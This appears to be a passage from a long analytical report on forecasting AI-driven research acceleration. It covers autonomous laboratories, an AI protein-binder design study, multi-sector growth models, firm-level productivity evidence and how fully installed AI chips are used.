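Robots can also manage long procedures with many instruments. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which several AI agents control more than 20 kinds of equipment. In one test it stored digital data in DNA and read the data back without error, which took 11,382 instrument operations. People still restocked supplies and maintained the machines. According to Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026), AutoDNA completed several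 procedures 3.2 times faster by running them at the same time. That should get more work out of the same equipment, but a single experiment may take as long as before.

Robots do much worse when they have to handle ordinary objects. *Labference* (2026) tested two robot-control models on a weighing task that required choosing the right weight and placing it correctly. The models succeeded in 16% and 8% of 50 attempts. Most attempts failed because the robot chose the wrong weight, although one model also often failed after choosing correctly. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the AutoLabs system translated scientists' requests into robot instructions. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that the robot fully carried out only two of five test experiments.

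The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that AI systems can close parts of the research loop within a "bounded apparatus", but that nobody has demonstrated a general AI scientist that works unattended. It also cites a finding that models that answer scientific questions well are not reliably competent in the laboratory, so scores on written science tests are a poor guide to how soon AI could run a materials laboratory.

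AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, a system generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast and 16 amino acids. The researchers chose to test hypotheses about only five of the amino acids, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*. When equipment is scarce, useful results per machine-hour are a better measure than the number of hypotheses. *ENPIRE* (2026), in which agents run experiments on real robots, introduces measures of this kind.

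### Protein binders and outside tests

The best-checked result so far comes from protein design. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target protein, as many medicines do. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports an Anthropic study in which Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview designed binders for 16 targets. Anthropic chose the targets and wrote a 16,000-word prompt explaining how to run a design project, then left the scientific decisions to the models. The models used publicly available protein-design software for 24 to 48 hours and returned 30 ranked designs per target.

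Anthropic ordered every design, unchanged, from two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience. The firms received the designs in shuffled order and did not know which model had made them or how it had ranked them. One target clumped together during testing and gave no usable result. The models succeeded on 14 of the other 15, and 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives 10 to 15% as the typical rate for the field.

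The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* points out that the headline numbers are Anthropic's own. Anthropic combined the two firms' results under a rule it wrote after both had reported. This hardly affected the total, since Adaptyv Bio alone had classified 336 designs as binders. The comparison with human designers is weaker. On the target RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, against 9 of 245 in an open competition, but the models' reading list included the competition's results. Anthropic also did not give a human team the same tools and budget.

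Early projects to design protein binders screened 10,000 to 100,000 designs, while recent methods need only tens to hundreds. Specialised protein models had achieved most of that reduction before agents took over the work. Claude's ranking helped somewhat in choosing what to test, since its top-ranked designs bound 49% of the time. But the ranking closely followed the software's own scores and predicted binding no better than they did.

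The software's scores also didn't predict the worst results. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein bound to it in the laboratory, although their scores were almost as good as those of designs for much easier targets. If simulations are least reliable on unfamiliar problems, researchers will still need many physical tests where discoveries would be most valuable.

Anthropic says that laboratory validation still takes weeks. If designing used to take three weeks and testing takes four, cutting the design time to two days shortens the project from 49 days to 30, making it about 1.6 times as fast. The study also stopped after one round, so it provides evidence about proposing designs but not about learning from results. A protein binder doesn't improve the next AI system, so the study supports a forecast of AI self-improvement only to the extent that similar skills carry over to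 chips and their materials.

Some laboratory delays come from scheduling rather than physical work. In the same post, Anthropic describes a contract laboratory whose instrument took two or three minutes to record a spectrum of a chemical sample, but whose finished report arrived four days later. Claude processed the raw data in 23 minutes. The laboratory ran a follow-up test on the third day, so the sample wasn't idle the whole time, but other jobs caused some of the delay. Better scheduling could shorten delays like this without any advance in robotics.

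### When a laboratory grades its own results

The A-Lab, an autonomous materials laboratory in Berkeley, is the standard example of why results need checking. In 2023 its developers announced that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days of continuous operation, though IT之家 gives the count as 36 of 57. In 2024, a group of chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the published data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They judged the software that interpreted the X-ray measurements unreliable, and thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials whose atoms are arranged less regularly than predicted.

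Poor measurement can easily produce a result like this. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts really work, and the software recognises 9 of them but also accepts 18 of the 90 failures. The laboratory then reports 27 successes, only a third of them real. In a closed loop, the system also uses the 18 false successes to plan its next experiments, and running the loop faster only produces false results sooner.

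Forecasters should therefore count a result from an autonomous laboratory as evidence only after someone else has confirmed it with separate measurements. The binder study meets this standard for whether the proteins bind, but not for whether they do anything useful. Outsiders have not yet confirmed the October chemistry result.

### Partial automation across linked sectors

None of these cases comes close to automating a whole field. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) argue that explosive growth may not require full automation of a field, if progress in each research field speeds up the others enough.

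Their model divides research into sectors, and ideas get harder to find within each one. But a discovery in one sector can make research in others more productive, as when better chips let software researchers run more experiments. Automation strengthens this technological feedback because machines that do research improve as technology improves. Higher output also pays for more research, creating an economic feedback. Growth becomes explosive if the two feedbacks together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

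Two feedbacks that are each too weak alone can be strong enough together. Suppose, in an invented example, that every 1% gain in software leads directly to a further 0.8% gain in software and a 0.25% gain in hardware, while every 1% gain in hardware leads to a further 0.5% gain in both.

1. A 1% gain in software grows to 5% through software's own feedback (1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5).
2. The 5% gain in software raises hardware by 1.25%.
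3. Hardware's own feedback doubles this to 2.5%.
4. The 2.5% gain in hardware raises software by 1.25%.

The original 1% has come back as 1.25%, so the next trip round starts with more than the last, and growth accelerates. If software raised hardware by only 0.15% instead of 0.25%, the original 1% would come back as 0.75% and the effect would die away. When each sector's own feedback is below 1, the condition is

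(effect of software on hardware) × (effect of hardware on software) > (1 − software's own feedback) × (1 − hardware's own feedback)

In the example, the left side is 0.125 and the right side is 0.1. If software's own feedback were 0.56, the rough figure derived earlier from Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, the right side would be 0.22, and the links between the sectors would have to be much stronger.

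Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI. With software research fully automated and only 5% automation in other sectors, it reached a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years. The model needs little automation outside software, but full automation of software research is a very demanding assumption. The result also depends on how strongly discoveries in one sector help the others, which is hard to measure. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result as long as AI takes on new tasks fast enough.

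The most serious doubts concern parallel work and delay. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects to standard growth models' assumption that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Researchers can only divide a problem into so many useful pieces. Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, though possibly later.

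Burtsev's model includes a delay between an improvement and the better research it leads to. This delay is especially long when the improvement is a new chip. In the two-sector example, a gain grows by 25% with each cycle of improvement and research, so it doubles after about three cycles. Doubling therefore takes about three years if each cycle takes one year, but more than nine if each cycle has to wait three years for a new chip.

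### Results that would change a forecast

A single successful run in an autonomous laboratory should barely change a forecast, since well-funded teams will keep producing them whether or not an acceleration is coming. A series of runs would be stronger evidence. Suppose the time and cost per independently confirmed result halved each year for three years, in the same field and with problems of similar difficulty. The forecaster who starts at 20% might give this a 70% chance if a self-sustaining acceleration is coming and 50% if it isn't. Seeing this trend would raise her forecast to 26%, and not seeing it would lower her forecast to 13%.

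Gains that reach AI hardware deserve more weight. She might put the chances at 35% and 10% that two successive AI chips would go from first plans to volume production in half the usual time, with the company able to show that AI had done most of the design work. Her forecast would rise to 47% if this happened and fall only to 15% if it didn't, because software could still accelerate for a while by itself. The gain would have to show up in the computing done per dollar or per unit of electricity, since a company can also save time by changing less between generations.

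Her forecast of a long acceleration should fall if AI did nearly all the chip design and new generations of chips still arrived only every two years. It should also fall if outside laboratories repeatedly failed to confirm results from autonomous ones, or if the cost per confirmed result stopped falling because reagents and machine time had come to make up most of it. None of this would rule out a short acceleration in software.

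Hardware evidence will come late because a chip whose designers started using today's agents in 2026 is unlikely to reach data centres in large numbers before 2028. A lack of AI-driven hardware gains in 2027 would therefore give forecasters almost no information. Before the finished chips arrive, they could check whether chip companies' design times are getting shorter and whether fewer first batches are faulty.

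## Whether productivity gains in firms last

Ordinary firms matter to a forecast of AI self-improvement for two reasons, even though they don't build AI models. First, they show whether time saved on single tasks lasts in an organisation, where other people have to check the work and fit it in with everything else. AI companies face the same problem, and Anthropic has said that human code review is slowing it down. Second, firms pay for AI, and AI companies spend much of that money on more computing power.

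### How customers pay for the next model

A better model is worth more to customers, so the company that sells it earns more. The company can buy more chips for training, trial runs and its own research agents, which help it build an even better model. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop. The loop can run through the whole economy, or through one company's revenue without any visible change in national output.

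The earlier calculation of feedback strength held computing power fixed. Chips that a company buys with its revenue from better AI are part of the feedback, whereas chips that it buys with investors' money are an outside input. Leaving out the effect of extra data, the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration becomes

f + 6.5y + (6.5y × r × s) > 1

Here f is the strength of the research feedback alone, y is the percentage growth in the company's budget per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, r is the return to research, and s is the share of research effort that comes from compute. The second term covers spending on training, and the third covers spending on experiments and research agents.

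With the earlier figures of 0.56 for f and 1 for r, and two-thirds for s, the condition holds if y is above about 4%. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue roughly triples each year. If revenue triples while a company's models gain 16 points, revenue grows by about 7% a point, well above the 4% threshold. But if AI only speeds up staff, f is about 0.2 and the threshold rises to just over 7%.

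This rough calculation assumes that chip prices stay the same however many chips companies buy, and that revenue grows only because models get better. Some of the growth surely comes from customers who are just starting to use AI. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the condition themselves, and they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop.

They also point out that AI companies' budgets depend mostly on investors' expectations and much less on current revenue. Investors can therefore keep funding chip purchases for years while customers gain little. If investors lose patience, the money could stop quickly.

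### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could also get much better at AI research without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues call skills that improve algorithms narrow capabilities, and skills that raise output in the wider economy broad capabilities. Narrow capabilities are enough for AI to speed up its own development. An agent that makes training runs cheaper can speed up the next round of research even if it can't do useful work for an insurance company.

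AI could speed up AI research without speeding up most work in other firms, because algorithms are relatively easy to test, while good training data may be scarce for much of that other work. But mathematics and most programming are also easy to test, so even a narrow acceleration would affect some industries. A narrow system might also discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, which would quickly make them better at everything else.

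Current AI use fits either possibility. Anthropic (2026) reports that in November 2025, computing and mathematical tasks made up a third of conversations in its consumer app and nearly half of the traffic from businesses that build Claude into their own software. But office and administrative work had risen three percentage points since August, to 13% of that business traffic.

Weak results from firms should lower a forecast less than they seem to, because an acceleration could be narrow. Suppose the forecaster who starts at 20% thinks weak results are 70% likely without an acceleration and only 20% likely with one. Seeing weak results will then lower her forecast to 7%. If she allows for a narrow acceleration and raises her 20% estimate for weak results with an acceleration to 50%, her forecast will fall only to 15%. She should still lower it somewhat, because a narrow acceleration would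 earn little from customers and would need existing chips or investors' money to continue.

### Gross gains, net gains and the J-curve

A firm's net gain from AI is its gross gain minus the output lost to reviewing and correcting the AI's work and integrating it into the rest of the business. In an invented example, AI helps a team produce 25% more. Reviewing and correcting the extra work reduces that gain by 10 percentage points. In the first year, training people, connecting software and changing procedures reduce it by another 20 points.

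| Year | Gross gain | Review and repair | Integration | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 10 | 20 | −5 |
| Second | 25 | 10 | 3 | 12 |
| Third, if the gross gain fades | 15 | 10 | 3 | 2 |

A study of the first year would conclude that AI makes the team less productive, and a study of the second would find a substantial gain. Neither result could be used to predict the third year. The gross gain might fade because the team has finished the jobs that suited AI best, or because nobody understands the code AI wrote well enough to change it.

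The dip and recovery in the first two years is an example of what the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a technology with many uses must also invest in skills and new ways of working. Official statistics count the staff hours spent on this as a cost but don't count the resulting know-how as an asset. Measured productivity therefore looks too low at first and too high later, when the firm benefits from know-how that never appeared in its accounts.

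In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that firms were investing heavily in computers but little of the effect showed up in productivity statistics. Later research found that the investment paid off after a delay, in firms that also reorganised their work.

Any firm that is losing money on AI can excuse the loss by claiming to be in the early dip of the J-curve, but this claim implies that its integration costs will fall. The firm can test this by recording the hours its staff spend on integration. If those hours are as high in the second year as in the first, the J-curve doesn't explain the loss.

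### Randomised trials of older tools

The most careful studies have mostly tested tools that are now out of date. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials in which Microsoft, Accenture and another large company gave randomly chosen developers an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Across 4,867 developers, the assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, but the margin of error is about 20 points either way, so the true gain could have been small.

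In a 2025 trial, METR took 246 real tasks from 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

METR then began a larger follow-up, but by February 2026 the comparison was becoming unreliable because many developers didn't want to work without AI, and some held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. The raw estimates had moved towards a gain. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, since the missing tasks were the ones that suited AI.

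In METR's May 2026 survey, technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI. Developers in the first trial had worked at about two-thirds of the speed they thought they had. If the survey respondents overestimated by as much, their true productivity with AI would be between slightly lower than without it and about 1.3 times as high. They may well have been more accurate, since the tools had improved a lot, but the survey alone can't show whether they were. None of these studies followed the same teams long enough to show whether a gain lasts.

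### A company that set out to double its output

The longest detailed record, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before merging it into the shared code. The company paid for AI tools without limiting how much anyone used them.

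The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average in early 2025. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to coworkers whose use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Two other methods put the average gain at 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

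The gain grew from about 1.5 times after three months of using AI to 2 times after nine. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

The main burden fell on reviewers. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share that no person reviewed went from 11% to 32%, so the number of such pull requests increased about nine-fold. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and their coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

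So far this hasn't caused an obvious drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature. But these measures don't capture problems that develop slowly, such as code becoming hard to maintain. If unreviewed changes contain faults that surface after two years, repairs will offset some of the gain after the study has ended.

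The company's spending on one of its tools, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. If a developer costs $200,000 a year, the later figure is about 5% of that, so the developer has to become about 5% more productive, after all other costs, to pay for the tool. If spending rose another twentyfold, the tool would cost as much as the developer. An AI company's revenue can grow very fast while customers spend this little, but after that it can grow only as fast as their net gains, unless the company finds new customers.

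He and colleagues consider the company close to a best case, so other firms will probably gain less. Its developers gained about 44% in codebases started since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, a result that could be due to chance. AI companies mostly work with new code too, so the 44% figure may better predict their gains.

### Code that doesn't reach users

Merging a pull request is not the same as releasing a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI without leaving a public trace.

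Researchers compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents that work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents that complete a task alone. Together, these tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions that users can install) by only 30%. The separate effects of autocomplete and interactive agents also shrink from commits to projects to releases.

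| Outcome 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. At each stage, people have to work on the previous stage's output, such as by reviewing it or deciding whether it is ready to ship. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output and this human effort are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If the two inputs start out equally important, the formula used earlier for labour and compute implies that an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26%.

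If AI research had the same bottlenecks, a company could multiply its code many times and barely speed up. But the estimated elasticity of about 0.25 describes a period when people did most of the work that follows coding. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review spread within months of the target. If agents also take over testing and releasing, the estimate will no longer apply. It would be a better guide to AI companies if the elasticity stayed near 0.25 over several more generations of tools.

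Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, that firms still use workflows from before AI. He advises them to make teams smaller and move people to the end of the process, where work now piles up. The J-curve describes this kind of reorganisation, which could raise the low figure for releases even if the models stay the same.

More releases don't guarantee more value either. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any store they checked. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take a long time to discover good ones. The data also exclude software that firms write for themselves, where much of AI's benefit could be.

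The study found that users of autocomplete in 2022 made 61% more commits in the first ten weeks, 40% more in the next ten and 36% more in the ten after that. Some of the initial increase probably came from experimentation, but more than half of it remained. For interactive agents, the gain fell from 115% to 90%, then rose to 109%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the recovery mainly to better models. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain declined and levelled off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The early users of autocomplete, whose model didn't change, saw no such rise. A study by He and colleagues instead found that gains grew as each developer used AI more, but it couldn't separate this from the effect of better models. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, before any of the three releases they studied, it appeared to have as large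 an effect as the real ones, because their method was picking up the company's general rise in AI use.

The forecast depends partly on whether developers gain mainly from learning to use the tools or from better models. If they gain mainly from learning, the benefit should survive a pause in model releases but will level off once they have learned. Gains from better models can keep growing as long as the models improve, and they give customers a reason to pay for each new generation. A firm could tell the two apart by keeping some randomly chosen teams on an older model for six months while the others upgrade.

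### What executives report

Across whole firms, the effect has been much smaller. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

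In NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, more than two-thirds of the executives surveyed used AI regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what someone got done in that time, their weekly output would rise by less than 4%. Three central banks and a university asked firms in four countries the same questions, so the results are comparable. They are good evidence that AI had not yet changed most firms, but poor evidence about firms that use agents heavily.

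In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 39% of respondents reported some effect of AI on their organisation's operating profit (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). A year later, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) put the share at 37%. The 2026 survey had 1,719 responses, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, so the two-point change could easily be chance.

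Adoption grew over that year, and profits may simply lag behind it. The share of large organisations scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40%, although it stayed at 22% among smaller ones. ICT Business' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns* reports that 44% of the organisations using AI had begun scaling it across the enterprise, up from 38%. Yet only 10% of respondents were scaling agents in software engineering, where the evidence of gains is best.

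The 37% figure also does not measure the size of the benefit, because a firm whose profit rises by 1% counts the same as one whose profit rises by 20%. The total benefit could grow several times over without changing the share, or could fall if firms already reporting a benefit began to see less of it. A better survey would measure the size of the effect in the same firms each year.

These firms are still willing to spend. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports that operating costs limit AI use at several companies, but most organisations plan to invest more. So for now, the financing loop doesn't depend on large profits from AI. Customers may be paying for gains they expect later, as investors are.

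### What a convincing study would need

To find out whether gains last, researchers would have to follow matched pairs of firms for at least two years. Both firms in a pair should be in the same industry and be similar in size, growth and age of software. It would be hard to find willing firms that use no AI, and METR's follow-up shows that such a comparison can go badly wrong. Researchers could instead randomly give one firm in each pair a generous budget for the newest agents and the other a small one.

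The firms' accounts have to include every cost of using AI. Subscriptions are easy to count, but the firms would also have to record time spent reviewing, repairing and supervising AI's work, training staff and connecting systems, as well as losses from mistakes that reached customers. They should report one-off costs separately from recurring ones, so that a first-year loss from integration doesn't look like a permanent failure.

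Productivity measurements have to hold quality constant, or a firm could appear more productive by making worse products. Experts who don't know how much AI a firm used could grade a random sample of its work at delivery and again a year later. If quality differs, researchers can add the cost of bringing the worse product up to the standard of the better one.

Finally, the study should use measures of output that reaches customers, such as active users of new features, resolved support requests or sales at constant prices. Counts of commits and pull requests would help explain a result but shouldn't be the basis for it.

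Such a study would have to be fairly large. If two-year productivity growth typically varies by 10 percentage points between similar firms, researchers would need about 64 firms per group to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference, and about 400 per group for a 2-point difference. Matching firms closely could reduce these numbers. The 28-month study by He and colleagues is long enough, but it covers only one company and counts pull requests.

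### Which results should change a forecast

The chances in this table are rough judgements for the forecaster who starts at 20%.

| Observation by the end of 2029 | Chance if a self-sustaining acceleration is coming | Chance if it is not | Forecast if it appears | Forecast if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60% of firms report some effect on profit | 50% | 38% | 25% | 17% |
| Firms with generous AI budgets keep a net gain of at least 15% for two years | 45% | 25% | 31% | 15% |
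| Agents at least double the number of releases that customers use | 35% | 12% | 42% | 16% |
| Firms cut total AI spending for a full year because it costs more than it brings in | 10% | 25% | 9% | 23% |

The share of firms that report some profit should barely change her forecast, because ordinary software could also raise that share. A lasting net gain of 15% would be more informative because it would show that firms can keep paying for better models. But AI could produce the same gain without ever leading to an acceleration.

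A forecaster should give the most weight to product releases. If firms released twice as many products and people used them, agents would have overcome the bottlenecks in review, testing and judgement that hold firms back now. AI companies need to overcome the same bottlenecks. The result would matter more if it came from large, complicated software than from small apps that one person can build.

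A fall in spending would weaken the financing loop directly, unless it resulted only from lower prices or a recession. It would be a stronger reason to lower her forecast than a disappointing survey, because firms that expect the later gains of a J-curve normally keep investing.

Results from firms and AI companies could also conflict. Net productivity gains in firms might shrink to a few percentage points while outside audits found that AI contributed more to AI research with every generation. That would fit a narrow acceleration, within AI research but not the wider economy, and a forecaster should then give the audits more weight. But she should expect the acceleration to be shorter, because without paying customers it would last only as long as existing chips kept yielding progress or investors kept paying for more chips.

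## How fully installed AI hardware is used

Chips help research only when they are running, and some of the newest ones are in warehouses. In August 2026 Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia's AI servers, and about $3 billion worth each month after that, although some of its data centres lacked the electricity to run more. Singh (2026), in *Explained*, uses the industry's term "dark GPUs" for chips that a company has bought but can't switch on or fully use.

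Utilisation is the share of installed computing capacity that does useful work. Changes in this share can distort a forecast. A low but steady share would do little harm, because a company that always gets useful work from 30% of its capacity still doubles that work when it doubles its capacity. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency and research inputs both tripled each year, which gives a return to research of 1. If utilisation had fallen by a sixth each year, inputs would have grown only 2.5-fold and the return would be 1.2, so the feedback would be about 20% stronger than they calculated.

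### From installed chips to useful work

Hardware can lack power, have power but no job, or have a job and still do much less arithmetic than it could. A simple way to combine these is

useful work = installed capacity × share powered × share of powered chips allocated to a job × share of peak arithmetic achieved

Suppose a company has 100 units installed and then doubles its capacity, but can find jobs for only half of the powered chips.

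| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | 100 | 200 |
| Powered (90%) | 90 | 180 |
| Allocated (80% before, 50% after) | 72 | 90 |
| Useful work (40% of peak) | 28.8 | 36 |

The number of chips has doubled, but useful work has risen only 25%. If allocation later rose from 50% back to 80%, useful work would increase by 60% without any new chips, and an outsider might credit the faster progress to AI researchers.

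The share of peak arithmetic has a standard measure in training, called model FLOP utilisation (MFU). A FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

MFU = arithmetic the model needs for the data processed each second ÷ (number of chips × peak arithmetic per chip per second)

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 420 billion operations per token. A thousand chips that can each do 989 trillion operations a second could process at most about 2.4 million tokens a second. If they process 940,000, their model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is 40%. The chips spend most of the remaining time waiting for data or for other chips. The "GPU utilisation" that monitoring software displays is the share of time in which a chip is doing anything at all, so it can be near 100% while the MFU is 20%.

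AI can help raise utilisation. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, enough to serve 25% more on the same budget. This is a small feedback loop, and it has a limit. In the example above, perfect use of every chip would multiply useful work by about 3.5 at most, and any further gain would have to come from methods that need less arithmetic for the same result.

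### Scattered measurements

No public series tracks these shares across the AI industry, and there is no figure for unpowered chips even at Amazon. Báo Mới's *Amazon mua máy chủ AI hàng tỷ USD* notes that nobody outside the company knows how many servers are in storage, what they are worth or how long they stay there. Amazon told Business Insider, which broke the story, that keeping finished hardware near its destination is good practice. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* points out that the emails behind the story don't show that all the incoming servers are idle.

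Spending $5 billion on AI hardware would also add little to Amazon's total data-centre capacity. A rack of 72 chips needs up to 142 kilowatts. If a rack costs about $4 million, $5 billion buys 1,250 racks, which need up to about 180 megawatts. Amazon already operates 13.9 gigawatts of data centres, according to research cited in Wallstreetcn's *媒体爆料* (2026), so the racks would add about 1.3%. They would be a larger share of Amazon's AI capacity, because the 13.9 gigawatts also power ordinary cloud services.

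Ed Zitron, an analyst and critic of the AI build-out, gives a much higher estimate for the whole industry. Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026) reports that he thinks chips worth $200 billion to $300 billion could be in storage or without power. Even if six companies each stored $3 billion worth of servers a month and never switched any on, they would need 11 months to reach $200 billion. That is possible, but the estimate needs better support to justify lowering a forecast.

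Evidence on allocation is either old or narrow. A 2019 study of about 96,000 jobs on a Microsoft cluster found that chips with a job were busy only about 52% of the time, and that jobs that failed or that users stopped took up 55% of all chip time. In 2025, Alibaba Cloud researchers reported that 17.7% of the chips in its model marketplace handled only 1.35% of requests, because rarely used models had chips reserved for them. Letting such models share chips reduced the number they needed from 1,192 to 213. Neither case is a good guide to a leading AI company in 2026, but both show that allocated chips may be doing very little.

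The best available figures are for large training runs. Google reported a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 46% for its PaLM model in 2022 and calculated 21% for OpenAI's older GPT-3. Meta reported 38 to 43% for Llama 3 in 2024, on up to 16,384 chips. Companies chose to publish these results, and engineers had worked hard to speed up the runs.

Other work uses chips less fully. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% utilization for pretraining on the restricted chips available in China. They assume lower utilization for reinforcement learning, in which models spend much of their time generating text, though the range is 5 to 20% in the main article and 1 to 10% in the appendix. If a company moves half its chip time from pretraining at 40% utilization to reinforcement learning at 10%, its average falls to 25% even though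 neither kind of work has become less efficient.

Capacity figures in watts also include electricity used for other things. In TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*, an Nvidia executive estimates that 60 to 70% of a data centre's electricity goes to AI work, about 20% to cooling and power conversion, and another 10% to badly configured racks, failures and restarts. Nvidia is promoting more efficient designs, so it has an interest in describing current ones as wasteful. These losses overlap with the shares in the formula, so multiplying them in would count some idle chips twice.

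### What a longer wait for power does

Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be 32 gigawatts short of the power they need through 2028, more than twice what Amazon operates now. Amazon has another 44 gigawatts in development. Electricians and plumbers are so scarce in west Texas that the company is building housing for workers, who will stay for the two or three years the projects take. Amazon also tracks the risk of losing power it has secured, because under some agreements a project that misses a deadline loses its grid allocation. In 2023, the executive in charge of this infrastructure promised that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, would end its capacity shortage before 2027, but Amazon now expects demand to exceed capacity in 2027 as well.

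A constant delay between buying chips and powering them wouldn't change the growth rate of working capacity. If purchases triple every year and each chip waits six months for power, working capacity also triples every year, six months later. If the wait lengthens from six months to a year over the course of one year, working capacity grows just 1.7-fold that year. If the wait then shrinks back to six months over the following year, working capacity grows 5.2-fold. Growth in working capacity would slow sharply and then speed up even though purchases grew steadily, and neither change would be due to AI doing research.

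### Spending, revenue and rent

Capital spending depends on when a company pays as well as how much it buys. Amazon used to pay for servers after installing them, but now takes ownership of some before the site is ready. Those servers therefore count as spending earlier, which can cause a one-off jump without any extra computing. Amazon is also trying to sell about $8 billion worth of chips to investors and rent them back, which would reduce its recorded assets without taking any chips out of use. Its planned $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 also covers other businesses.

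AWS's revenue grew 37% to $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and customers had signed contracts for another $496 billion, nearly three years' revenue at that rate. The contracts are good evidence of demand, but they don't show that the hardware to fulfil them is running. Amazon's free cash flow over 12 months fell from $18.2 billion to -$7.6 billion, as we would expect when a company buys equipment long before the equipment earns anything.

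Industry totals are an even poorer guide to AI research. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending is close to $1 trillion a year, but that OpenAI uses only about 10% of the world's AI compute. OpenAI could double its compute by increasing its share to 20%, even if nobody made another chip. Ownership can also mislead. For example, SpaceX now rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

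Revenue per unit of capacity comes closer to measuring use. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* gives OpenAI's revenue and its capacity in gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates the same capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Year | Revenue | Gigawatts | H100-equivalents | Revenue per gigawatt | Revenue per H100-equivalent |
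|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | 0.2 | 103,000 | $10 billion | $19,400 |
| 2024 | $6 billion | 0.6 | 386,000 | $10 billion | $15,500 |
| 2025 | $20 billion | 1.9 | 1.7 million | $10.5 billion | $11,800 |

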